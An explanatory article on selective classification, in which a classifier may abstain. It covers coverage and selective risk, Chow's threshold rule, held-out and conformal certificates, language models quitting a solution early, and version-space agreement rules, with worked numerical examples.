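# Selective classification with abstention, and agreement among consistent hypotheses as a certificate

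## What it means for a classifier to abstain

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A selective classifier can also abstain, which means it returns no label and leaves the input to a person or a slower test. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, and much of the literature since then calls it classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the newer name, selective classification, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), and gave the definitions that most later work uses.

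Abstention is useful in fields where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and engineering as examples. The model handles the inputs it is likely to get right, and experts concentrate on the rest.

### The pair (f, g)

A selective classifier consists of a prediction function f, which maps an input x to a label, and a selection function g, which maps x to 1 or 0. The classifier outputs f(x) when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. El-Yaniv and Wiener also let g(x) take values between 0 and 1, which give the probability of answering. Most practical systems use no randomness and answer whenever a score computed for the input reaches a threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines selective classification this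 way.

The definition does not require g to depend on f. Hendrickx and colleagues describe three designs: g can filter inputs before they reach f, using only the input; g can use f's output; or f and g can be trained together as one network. A filter placed before f can detect an input unlike anything in the training data, but it cannot detect that f's two best classes score nearly the same, because it has no access to the scores.

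### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how well the pair does. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label:

Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

Here X is a random input, Y its true label, E the average over all inputs that may occur, and ℓ the loss, usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With that loss, selective risk is the error rate among the answers.

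If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 images and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%, and its selective risk is 8/800, or 1%. Dividing the 8 errors by all 1,000 images instead would give a rate that abstaining can lower but never raise, even when the classifier abstains on images it would have labelled correctly.

Suppose further that f, with no option to abstain, would have made 50 errors on the 1,000 images. Then 42 of those errors are among the 200 images on which the classifier abstains. Abstaining on 200 images at random would have left about 40 errors among the 800 answers, a risk of 5%, the same as without abstention. The reduction in risk therefore comes entirely from which images g leaves out. Abstaining also loses the 158 correct answers that f would have given on those 200 images.

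Neither coverage nor selective risk means much without the other. A classifier that abstains on everything makes no mistakes but is useless. Its selective risk is 0/0, and authors use different conventions to assign it a value. El-Yaniv and Wiener treat the risk as trivially zero, while Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy at zero coverage to 0.

The risk-coverage curve is the usual way to show both numbers. It plots the selective risk against the coverage as the rule for answering is loosened. El-Yaniv and Wiener put risk on the horizontal axis, but recent papers mostly put coverage there. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules from mass spectra, is one of them. At full coverage, the selective risk is the ordinary error rate of f. Rabanser and Papernot work out the best curve that any g could produce for a given f. If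 f is right on a share a of all inputs, a perfect g could answer up to coverage a with no errors; at a higher coverage c, the accuracy can be at most a/c. In the example a is 95%, so a perfect g would have had zero risk at 80% coverage, compared with the 1% observed. On an actual curve, a stricter threshold can raise the selective risk if some of the highest-scoring answers are mistakes.

Which point on the curve to use depends on what is scarce. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three formulations: put a fixed penalty on each abstention, cap the risk and maximise coverage, or require a minimum coverage and minimise risk. A hospital whose radiologists can review only a fifth of its scans needs coverage of at least 80%. A regulator is more likely to cap the risk. The same choice arises for language models that may decline a question, and *Hierarchical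 Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats setting a threshold under a risk limit as the central problem for such models.

### What the learner has and what it assumes

A learning algorithm uses a training sample, which is a list of inputs with their labels, to pick one classifier from a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it can choose from. For example, the task might be to decide from the diameter of a skin lesion whether it is malignant, with a hypothesis class that contains every rule of the form "malignant if wider than t millimetres". If the sample consists of a benign lesion of 4 mm and a malignant one of 9 mm, every cut-off t from 4 up to but not including 9 fits it, and the sample gives no reason to prefer one of these cut-offs to another.

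The problem is realizable if some rule in the class labels every input correctly, including inputs outside the sample. For example, if all malignant lesions are wider than 6 mm and no benign ones are, a cut-off of 6 mm labels every lesion correctly.

Realizability can fail because the labels are noisy or because the hypothesis class is too limited. With noisy labels, one 7 mm lesion may be malignant and another benign, so no function of the diameter can classify both correctly. The class is too limited if, for example, the malignant lesions are exactly those between 5 and 10 mm. The diameter then determines the label, but no single cut-off reproduces it. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data solves neither problem.

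For problems that are not realizable, theorists use a weaker standard. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) requires that whenever the selective classifier answers, it give the same label as the best classifier in the class. Because that best classifier makes mistakes, a selective classifier can meet this standard and still have a selective risk above zero.

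Classifying an image takes more than one measurement, and a modern image classifier works in two stages. The larger part of the network turns the image into a vector, called its embedding. Similar images should have embeddings that are close together. The last part, the head, turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The experiments in *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) use a network called ResNet-18, which reduces each image to 512 numbers. The simplest head multiplies these numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class. With ten classes, this head has 5,130 adjustable numbers, compared with about 11 million in the rest of the network.

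This split is useful for theory because one can fix the embedding and consider only the heads that might sit on top of it, which keeps the hypothesis class modest. Whether the problem is realizable then depends heavily on the embedding. If it maps a malignant scan and a benign one to the same vector, no head can classify both correctly. Any guarantee about the heads also holds only for that embedding and must be recomputed after the network is retrained.

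### New inputs, or a fixed pool

El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the training sample and later inputs are drawn from the same probability distribution. A clinic that sees new patients every week is roughly in this position. Coverage and selective risk are then properties of this unknown distribution, and a test set only estimates them. If the 1,000 images above are such a test set, 8 errors in 800 answers are compatible with a true selective risk from about 0.4% to 2%.

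Other tasks come with a complete list of inputs. For example, a hospital archive might hold 10,000 unlabelled scans, and an expert might have time to label 50 of them. The archive is a fixed pool, and the 50 labels are the label budget. The task is to label or abstain on each of the other 9,950 scans, with no need to handle scans from future patients. This setting is called transductive. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, that this is easier than finding a rule that works for every possible input.

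On a fixed pool, the two measures are ratios of counts. Coverage is the number of scans with an answer divided by 10,000, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. If the classifier answers 6,000 scans and gets 60 wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1%, with no sampling error in either. Computing the risk requires the true labels, which the hospital does not have. Khosravani could compute it because the pools were standard test sets with known labels, and used the unbought labels only for scoring. The smallest budget in those experiments, 50 labels for 10,000 small photographs, has the same proportions as the archive. Khosravani's definition of coverage includes the bought points, but at this budget they can add at most half a percentage point.

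Labels are hard to obtain in medicine because annotation takes the time of radiologists or pathologists, and nobody else can do it. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) estimates how many labels a classifier needs to reach a target accuracy under nine ways of choosing which medical images to label, using pools that mostly held between about 5,000 and 7,100 images. For 85% accuracy on fetal ultrasound, the fitted curves gave 435 labels with the best method, 684 with random choice and 2,418 with the worst. The classifiers answered every image, so these figures don't measure the effect of abstention, but they show that the choice of images can matter more than a moderate change in the number labelled, and that a poorly suited method can do worse than random choice.

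The hospital can get some of the information needed for that choice before it pays for any labels. Given a trained network, it can compute the embeddings of all 10,000 scans. Methods such as the one in *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) use these embeddings to pick the first batch.

### Two reasons for having no answer

Two hypothetical scans from the archive illustrate different reasons for a classifier to abstain. Scan A shows a shadow that turns out to be malignant in half of all patients who have it, so even an expert who had seen every such case could do no better than guess. Scan B shows a rare but unmistakable condition, and none of the 50 labelled scans resembles it. Labelling one more well-chosen scan would resolve the uncertainty about Scan B.

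Statisticians call the uncertainty about scan A aleatoric and the uncertainty about scan B epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may think both answers equally likely in either case, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

A single probability doesn't show whether the hypotheses behind it agree. Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses about a scan remain. Their average probability of malignancy is 50% if both give 50%, but also if one gives 95% and the other 5%. In both cases, the best guess is wrong half the time.

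*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) uses regret to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Regret is how much worse the learner's guess does, on average, than the guess of someone who knows the true hypothesis. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely. If both give a label a 50% probability, the learner is wrong half the time, but so is someone who knows the true hypothesis. The regret is therefore zero, and the whole 50% error is aleatoric. If the hypotheses instead give the label probabilities of 95% and 5%, the learner is still wrong half the time, but someone who knows the true one is wrong only 5% of the time. That 5% is aleatoric, and the remaining 45% is epistemic.

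For a learner whose loss is its regret when it answers and a fixed amount when it abstains, the best rule is provably to abstain wherever the expected regret exceeds that amount. In a simulation with noisy cubic curves, repeated 3,000 times, this rule had the lowest regret across the range of coverages at every training-set size. With few examples, a rule based on total uncertainty did nearly as well, because most of the uncertainty then came from a lack of data. The simulation tests the theory more than its practical usefulness, since it scored the rules by regret, which this rule minimises, and drew its data from the family of curves that the learner assumed. The rule also answers on scan A, where its regret is zero but it is wrong half the time, which a hospital might not want.

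The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, if a blood test distinguishes the two groups of patients behind scan A, the uncertainty that seemed due to chance was due to missing information. However, a learner with more measurements per patient will also need more labels to make use of them. Error caused by a hypothesis class that is too limited is harder to categorize. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic because a better class would remove it. But more labels would not help, and Hendrickx and colleagues group it with noise under "ambiguity rejection", as opposed to "novelty rejection" for inputs unlike the training data.

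The two main families of abstention rules handle these causes differently. Confidence rules, which descend from Chow's, use the scores of one trained model. If those scores are accurate probabilities, the rule abstains on scan A. On scan B, the model's score may be high even though other models that fit the same 50 labels would give another answer. Agreement rules use the version space, the set of all hypotheses consistent with the known labels, so they are designed for cases like scan B. Khosravani describes abstention as a sign that the labels and assumptions do not determine the answer, however confident any one model is. In a realizable problem without noise, this is the only kind of uncertainty. With noise, all the remaining hypotheses may agree on the more likely label for scan A, but the patient's true label may still be the other one.

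## Abstaining when confidence is below a threshold

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares two prices. A wrong label costs 1, an abstention costs c, and a right label costs nothing. Let P(k | x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class k. Answering "k" then costs 1 − P(k | x) on average, which is the probability that the answer is wrong. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class. If p(x) is the probability of that class, answering costs 1 − p(x) and abstaining costs c, so the classifier should answer when

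1 − p(x) ≤ c, or equivalently p(x) ≥ 1 − c

and abstain otherwise. When the two sides are equal, both choices cost the same.

With c = 0.1, an error carries ten times the penalty of an abstention, and the threshold is 0.9. If a scan is benign with probability 97%, the expected penalty for answering is 0.03, so the classifier answers. If the probability is 80%, the expected penalty for answering is 0.2, so the classifier abstains, for a penalty of 0.1. Every answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, which keeps the selective risk at or below 10%. The risk is usually well below that, because most answers have confidence well above the threshold. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining never reduces the expected penalty once c reaches 0.5.

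The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. In the general form given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier computes the expected loss of each possible label and abstains if the smallest exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. Suppose that missing a malignant lesion has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.3. For a lesion with a 5% chance of being malignant, the expected loss is 0.5 for answering "benign" and 0.95 for answering "malignant". Both exceed 0.3, so the classifier should abstain, even though the lesion has a 95% chance of being benign.

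### Three problems with the same solution

A penalty for abstention can be hard to set, for instance when errors harm patients and abstentions use up radiologists' hours. The other two formulations avoid this by setting a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that if the true probabilities are known, one kind of rule solves all three problems. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, answers if that loss is below a threshold, and abstains if it is above. If the loss is exactly at the threshold, the classifier may have to decide at random whether to answer, with a fixed probability of answering.

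Suppose an archive contains three groups of scans. The classifier's error probability is zero on half of the scans, 4% on a quarter, and 20% on the last quarter. The cap on selective risk is 2%. If the classifier answers only the first two groups, coverage is 75% and the selective risk is 1.3%. Also answering one in nine scans from the third group, chosen at random, raises the risk to 2% and the coverage to 77.8%. The threshold is an error probability of 20%, ten times the cap, because the easier scans lower the average. A coverage floor of 77.8% leads to the same rule, and so does Chow's rule with c = 0.2, at which answering and abstaining have the same expected loss for the third group.

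The random choice matters only because a whole group of scans ties at the threshold. When ties are rare, a plain threshold is enough.

The proofs also hold for a suboptimal classifier, as long as the threshold applies to that classifier's own expected loss. For a cap or a floor, any confidence score that ranks the inputs correctly is enough, because one can adjust the threshold to match. With Chow's penalty for abstaining, the score's exact values also matter, because a threshold of 0.9 is correct only if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

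### Setting the threshold from held-out labels

A trained network's head gives one score per class, z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number for class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The most common confidence score is the largest of these numbers. These numbers are not the true class probabilities, so a network may give a confidence of 0.95 to every image in a group and be right on only 85% of them.

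Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* deals with this by measuring errors on labelled examples not used in training, instead of assuming the score is accurate. For a given threshold, the method counts the held-out examples that the classifier answers and the errors among them. The binomial distribution then gives an upper bound on the true selective risk. At 95% confidence, the bound is the largest risk at which the probability of seeing so few errors is still at least 5%. A binary search looks for a threshold that lets the classifier answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the bound below the target. Each threshold tried is another chance for a bound to be wrong, so the method divides the permitted 5% among them.

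Such a guarantee needs many labels. If the true selective risk is r, the probability of finding no error among n randomly drawn, answered examples is (1 − r)ⁿ. To certify a risk of 1% at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when r is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate on the examples it answers is below 1%, the classifier must answer 299 labelled examples without an error. With one error the requirement rises to 473 answered examples, and with two it rises to 628. At 80% coverage, getting 299 answers takes about 374 labelled examples. These figures assume a single threshold fixed in advance. Testing ten thresholds, with a 0.5% chance of failure allowed for each, requires 528 answered examples even if there are no errors.

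The hospital with 50 labels for 10,000 scans has far too few for this. If it used all 50 for certification and the classifier got every one right, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 5.8%, and no labels would be left for training. The held-out examples must also be a random sample of the inputs that the classifier will meet. Scans that the hospital chose to label because they looked informative for training don't meet that condition.

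### Learning when to abstain

Ordinary training does not adjust the softmax score for the purpose of abstaining. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, trains the selection function together with the classifier. It puts three heads on the same embedding. One gives class scores, and another gives a number g between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to select the input. For training images with losses ℓᵢ and selection values gᵢ, these two heads minimise

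Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, target coverage − average g)²

The first part of the loss is a smooth version of selective risk. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes coverage below the target, because the network could otherwise achieve a low loss by selecting a few easy images. The third head classifies every training image, selected or not, so that difficult images still contribute to training the embedding. After training, this head is no longer needed, and a threshold on g determines which inputs get an answer.

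Learned selection functions may contribute little. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) concluded that the leading methods did well because their training produced better classifiers, not because of their selection mechanisms. When they selected inputs by classification scores instead, results improved at every coverage level and on every dataset they tried.

### The area under the curve

Comparisons like this one need a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If R(c) is the selective risk at coverage c,

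AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc

and lower is better. This is also the average selective risk for a user whose required coverage is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On a test set, one sorts the examples from most to least confident, computes the error rate after each one, and averages the results.

Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The error rates among the first one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.197. If both errors came last, the AURC would be 0.13. The difference of 0.067, called the excess AURC, is due only to the order. The remaining 0.13 is due to the two errors, and no change in the confidence score can remove it. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a lower AURC than a less accurate one that orders its answers better.

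AURC also weights errors among the most confident answers heavily. If the most confident of the five answers were wrong, the curve would start at a risk of 100%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative area that weights each point on the curve by its coverage, so that an error at low coverage counts for less.

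### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, returns a set of labels instead of one. In its simplest form, one takes n held-out labelled examples and gives each a score equal to 1 minus the softmax value of its true class. With the scores in increasing order, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th score. For a new input, the set contains every class for which 1 minus the softmax value is at most q. If q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 0.15.

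The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the network is, though a poor network produces large sets. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new input is equally likely. With 99 held-out examples, the new input's value is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it is at most q.

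The classifier can therefore answer when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. However, the guarantee is an average over all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. Suppose 70% of inputs get a single label and 30% get a larger set that always contains the true one. The permitted errors, on 10% of inputs, can then all fall among the single labels, which makes the selective risk 10/70, or about 14%.

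*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026; first released in December 2025) gives a guarantee for the accepted inputs alone. The method accepts inputs whose confidence is above a threshold, then builds label sets for them. Computing the threshold from the held-out examples alone can destroy exchangeability, because it treats the new input differently from those examples. One version of the method therefore computes the threshold from the held-out examples and the new input together, treating them all alike, so the accepted examples remain exchangeable. If m of the held-out examples are accepted, the method makes the sets just large enough that their total loss on those examples is at most (m + 1)α − 1. With 99 accepted examples and α = 10%, up to nine sets may miss the true label.

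That version has to recompute the threshold for every new input. A second version computes both thresholds once and reuses them, with an extra safety margin. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues set this version to target 70% coverage and a risk of at most 10%. The measured risk was 9.5% to 9.6%, depending on the confidence level they required. On retinal photographs that clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease, it was 9.3% to 9.4%.

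Accepted photographs in the CIFAR-10 test still had 2.45 labels each on average, and accepted retinal photographs had 2.57 of the five possible grades. The method therefore often only narrows the options for an input it accepts. A system that must return a single label would have to abstain more often or use a better network.

### Why actual classifiers fall short of the ideal order

A guarantee on risk says little about how many inputs the classifier will answer, which depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot analysed this in October 2025. They compared the actual accuracy A(c) at coverage c with the accuracy under perfect ordering. For a classifier with accuracy a at full coverage, the gap is

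Δ(c) = min(1, a/c) − A(c)

Integrating the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the gap at 80% coverage was one percentage point.

Their theorem bounds the gap by a sum of terms, each for a different cause:

- Noise in the labels means that even the most probable class is sometimes wrong.
- A classifier from too limited a hypothesis class may not pick the most probable class.
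- The score may rank inputs that the classifier gets wrong above inputs it gets right.
- A finite test set gives only an estimate of the gap, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- Training may stop short of the best fit, or the test inputs may come from a different distribution.

These terms do not add up to the gap. For two classes, the printed formula for the second term compares the classifier's accuracy with the probability of one fixed class. The bound then fails for a classifier that always predicts that class and has a one-quarter chance of being right on each input. Comparing with the more probable class repairs the bound. But the first two terms then add up to the entire selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would hold without the ranking term. Rabanser and Papernot warn that the causes interact and are hard to separate. The theorem is more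 useful as a list of causes to check than as a way to divide the gap among them.

Engineers often calibrate a network by adjusting its confidence scores until answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. If the adjustment preserves the ranking of the scores, the classifier answers the same inputs at any given coverage, so the gap doesn't change. This holds independently of the bound. Such calibration helps with Chow's rule, which uses the value of the score, but not with a coverage floor.

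Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides all class scores by the same number T before the softmax. This can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three classes, but never when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give two inputs with class scores (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input becomes the more confident one. Such reversals need fairly special combinations of scores.

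Experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, are consistent with this. They used three networks of different sizes, and the results are averages over five runs. Temperature scaling made the confidence values more accurate but left the gap nearly unchanged. A training method that gradually replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions reduced the gap slightly. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced it most, because this changes how inputs are ranked by confidence.

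In a further test, a small additional network was trained to predict from a ResNet-18 embedding whether the classifier's answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over the softmax confidence score barely changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the advantage grew considerably, because the embedding contained signs of error that the softmax score did not reflect.

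Other experiments varied the remaining causes. On artificial data with two interlocking crescents of points, more noise lowered the accuracy at each coverage, and a more flexible classifier brought the curve closer to the ideal. Rotating, shearing or shifting the test points widened the gap. The gap also grew on photographs with added blur, fog or noise, and on cancer images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. In these cases, abstaining on the least confident inputs no longer reliably removed the errors.

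### Stopping a language model partway

A language model that solves a mathematics problem step by step can abstain before it finishes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate, from the model's internal state after each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the final answer will be correct. They trained it on completed solutions, labeling every position in a solution by whether the final answer was correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops and returns no answer.

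A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount r. Continuing is worthwhile if the probability of success is at least r, which is the threshold in Chow's rule with r in place of 1 − c. But this rule decides at every token, and a solution that looks poor early on may recover. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as deciding from the question alone, provided that the estimated probabilities are exact. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed later point if solutions recover in between.

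The experiments used two fairly small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on competition problems from OlympiadBench and school problems from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy on the problems that were answered. The alternative methods decided whether to abstain either from the question alone or after a fixed number of tokens.

| Model and problems | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Best alternative at 10% coverage |
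|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 43% | 91% | 75% |

On GSM8K, the two models had 87% and 88% accuracy without abstention. Both reached 92% at 90% coverage and 99% at 10% coverage. At 10% coverage on the competition and school problems, stopping partway saved 92% to 95% as much computation as deciding from the question alone whether to abstain.

Phi-3's result on OlympiadBench is a large improvement but still far from the ideal order. With perfect ordering, a model that can solve 16% of the problems could answer 10% without an error. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 answered 100 and got 36 wrong, and it abstained on roughly 96 that it would have solved.

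### Confident errors

Abstaining on the least confident inputs can raise the error rate. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had six language models break scientific claims and questions into simpler conditions. A separate network then compared each condition with the evidence, and the strength of its verdicts served as the confidence score. On claims from the SciFact collection, abstaining on the least confident fifth reduced the error rate for all six models, from about 60% to about 50%. On biomedical questions from PubMedQA, abstaining on the same fraction raised the error rate for all six, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. These increases are small, and the six results are not independent, since they share the same questions and evidence-checking network. Still, low confidence scores did not identify the answers most likely to be wrong on these questions.

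A threshold certified on held-out labels doesn't rule out confident errors, because it limits only the average error rate on the inputs the classifier answers. If scans of a rare condition make up 0.5% of the answered scans, the classifier can mislabel every one of them with high confidence and still have a selective risk below 1%.

Such errors can arise in a simple head that multiplies the embedding by a table of weights. With two classes, the softmax confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98%, and 8 gives 99.97%. The difference changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the embedding space, so it can keep growing far beyond the labelled examples. Scan B's embedding may lie far out in such a direction and get a confidence of 99.97%, while another head that fits the same 50 labels gives the opposite answer just as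 confidently.

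## Predicting only where every consistent hypothesis agrees

An agreement rule answers only when all the heads that fit the 50 labels, not just the one that training produced, give the same label. It would abstain on scan B because some of these heads disagree there.

The hypotheses that fit all the known labels form the version space. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a way to represent this set and to update it with each new example by eliminating the rules that conflict with it. The application was Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. For a hypothesis class H and labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), the version space is

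V = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}

The agreement region is the set of inputs to which every hypothesis in V gives the same label, and the disagreement region is all other inputs. A new label can only remove hypotheses from V, so the agreement region never shrinks.

In the simplest case, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and each hypothesis is a cut-off t that labels x positive if x ≥ t and negative otherwise. Suppose the inputs 0.1 and 0.35 are negative, and 0.6 and 0.9 are positive. The consistent cut-offs are those above 0.35 and up to 0.6. They all label inputs up to 0.35 negative and inputs from 0.6 upwards positive, but they disagree on inputs between those values. For the input 0.5, a cut-off of 0.4 gives "positive" and one of 0.55 gives "negative". The rule therefore abstains only between 0.35 and 0.6, and its coverage is 75% if inputs are spread evenly.

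The labels at 0.1 and 0.9 don't narrow the gap, because the other two already imply them. A fifth label at 0.2 wouldn't narrow it either, but one at 0.5 would narrow it to 0.35–0.5 if positive or 0.5–0.6 if negative.

The rule abstains if even one consistent hypothesis disagrees with the rest, however unusual that hypothesis is. At 0.36, it abstains even though 96% of the remaining range of cut-offs gives "negative". It assigns no probabilities to hypotheses, so it can't treat the other 4% as unlikely.

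### The consistent selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener call this rule the consistent selective strategy. In the pair (f, g), f is any hypothesis from the version space, and g(x) is 1 in the agreement region and 0 elsewhere. The choice of f doesn't affect the predictions, since the classifier predicts only where g(x) is 1, and all hypotheses in the version space agree there.

In a realizable problem with correct labels, this rule never makes a mistake on an input it answers. The proof is short:

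1. Some hypothesis f* in the class labels every input correctly. In particular it fits the training examples, so it is in V.
2. If x is in the agreement region, all hypotheses in V give x the same label. Both f and f* are in V, so f(x) = f*(x), which is the true label.

The guarantee holds however the hospital chooses the 50 scans it labels, unlike the held-out certificate for a confidence threshold. It also applies to each answer separately, so the classifier can't be wrong on every case of a rare condition while its average error stays low. Random sampling matters only for bounds on coverage.

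The guarantee depends on f* being in V, and a single wrong label can remove it. If someone records the input 0.1 as positive by mistake, no cut-off fits the four labels and the version space is empty. This is why the textbook ArtInt warns that version-space learning doesn't tolerate noise. An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong. Suppose instead that the mistake is at 0.35 and the true cut-off is 0.55. Cut-offs above 0.1 and up to 0.35 now fit all four labels, and all of them label the inputs from 0.35 to 0.55 positive. With evenly spread inputs, coverage is still 75%, but 27% of the answers are wrong, and these errors can't be detected from the labels.

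### No rule that must always be right can answer more

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other rule can have higher coverage than this one if it has to guarantee zero risk for every distribution of inputs and every true hypothesis in the class. The rule may still seem too cautious, since it abstains at 0.36 because of a few extreme cut-offs.

Suppose another rule is given the same sample and labels an input x₀ on which the consistent selective strategy abstains. Then V contains two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, that give x₀ different labels. The rule's label can match at most one of them. Say it differs from h₂'s. If h₂ were the true classifier, the examples would have the same labels, because h₂ fits them all. The rule would therefore give x₀ the same label, which would be wrong.

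This error counts towards the selective risk only if x₀ has nonzero probability. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore construct a distribution that gives each of the m training inputs a probability of (1 − ε)/m and x₀ a probability of ε. The original sample has a positive chance of appearing in m draws from this distribution, and when it does, the rival's selective risk is at least ε.

In the cut-off example, a rival that answers "positive" at 0.5 is wrong if the true cut-off is 0.55. Suppose it is, and that 0.5 occurs with probability 4% and each of the four training inputs with probability 24%. Four draws then yield the original four inputs, in some order, about 8% of the time, and each time the rival is wrong at 0.5. El-Yaniv and Wiener write out the proof only for deterministic rules, but answering x₀ only some of the time doesn't avoid the problem, because any positive chance of a wrong answer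 makes the risk positive.

The theorem doesn't apply to a user who accepts a few errors. The lecture notes *Selective Prediction* (Chen, 2017) present a method by Chaudhuri and Zhang for a fixed pool of n unlabelled inputs and an error allowance ε. The method assigns each input a probability of answering "positive" and a probability of answering "negative". It maximizes the sum of all these probabilities while keeping the expected number of wrong answers at or below εn, whichever hypothesis in V is true. With ε = 0, the result is the consistent selective strategy.

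For example, take a pool of 20 inputs, five of them between 0.35 and 0.6, and an allowance of 5%, which is one error. The consistent selective strategy answers the other 15. The method can also label the lowest of the five negative and the highest positive. The negative label is wrong only if the true cut-off lies below all five, and the positive label only if it lies above all five, so at most one is wrong. Coverage rises from 75% to 85%. The method can't answer any more inputs, because a second negative label would exceed the allowance if all five were positive, and a second positive label would exceed it if all five were negative. The allowance is a share of the whole pool, so the selective risk can be slightly higher than 5%, up to 1/17, or 5.9%.

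### A threshold on confidence gives a different rule

El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that their optimal rule is not a threshold on a soft score. In one dimension, the rule can happen to match a threshold on distance from the cut-off. If training returns the cut-off 0.475, midway between 0.35 and 0.6, the agreement region is exactly the set of inputs at least 0.125 away from it. If training returns 0.4, which fits the labels equally well, no threshold on distance gives the agreement region, because the input 0.35 has a certain label but is closer to the cut-off (0.05 away) than 0.55 (0.15 away), whose label is uncertain.

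Even a well-placed boundary can fail in two dimensions. Suppose the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are positive, (−1, −1) and (1, −1) are negative, and the hypotheses are all the ways to divide the plane with a straight line. The horizontal axis separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. The usual confidence score for a classifier that uses this line is a point's distance from the line, which for points above the axis is their height.

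The point (5, 2) has a high score because its height of 2 is twice that of the labelled positive points. But the line through the origin with slope 0.5 also separates the four labelled points, and it labels (5, 2) negative because its height there is 2.5. The separating lines all agree on "positive" for a point (a, b) exactly when b ≥ 1 and |a| ≤ b, so at any height, a point far enough to the side is in the disagreement region. Any threshold on height therefore either allows predictions on some of these points or rules them out everywhere above the axis. Scan B's embedding may also have a high score but lie in the disagreement region.

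Confidence scores can still be useful inside the disagreement region. El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest letting any existing abstention rule abstain only there. If the problem is realizable and the rule's classifier fits all the labels, every prediction this adds is correct, so the change can increase coverage but never selective risk. They report that this improved the risk-coverage curve of the usual distance-based rule for linear classifiers, though they give no figures.

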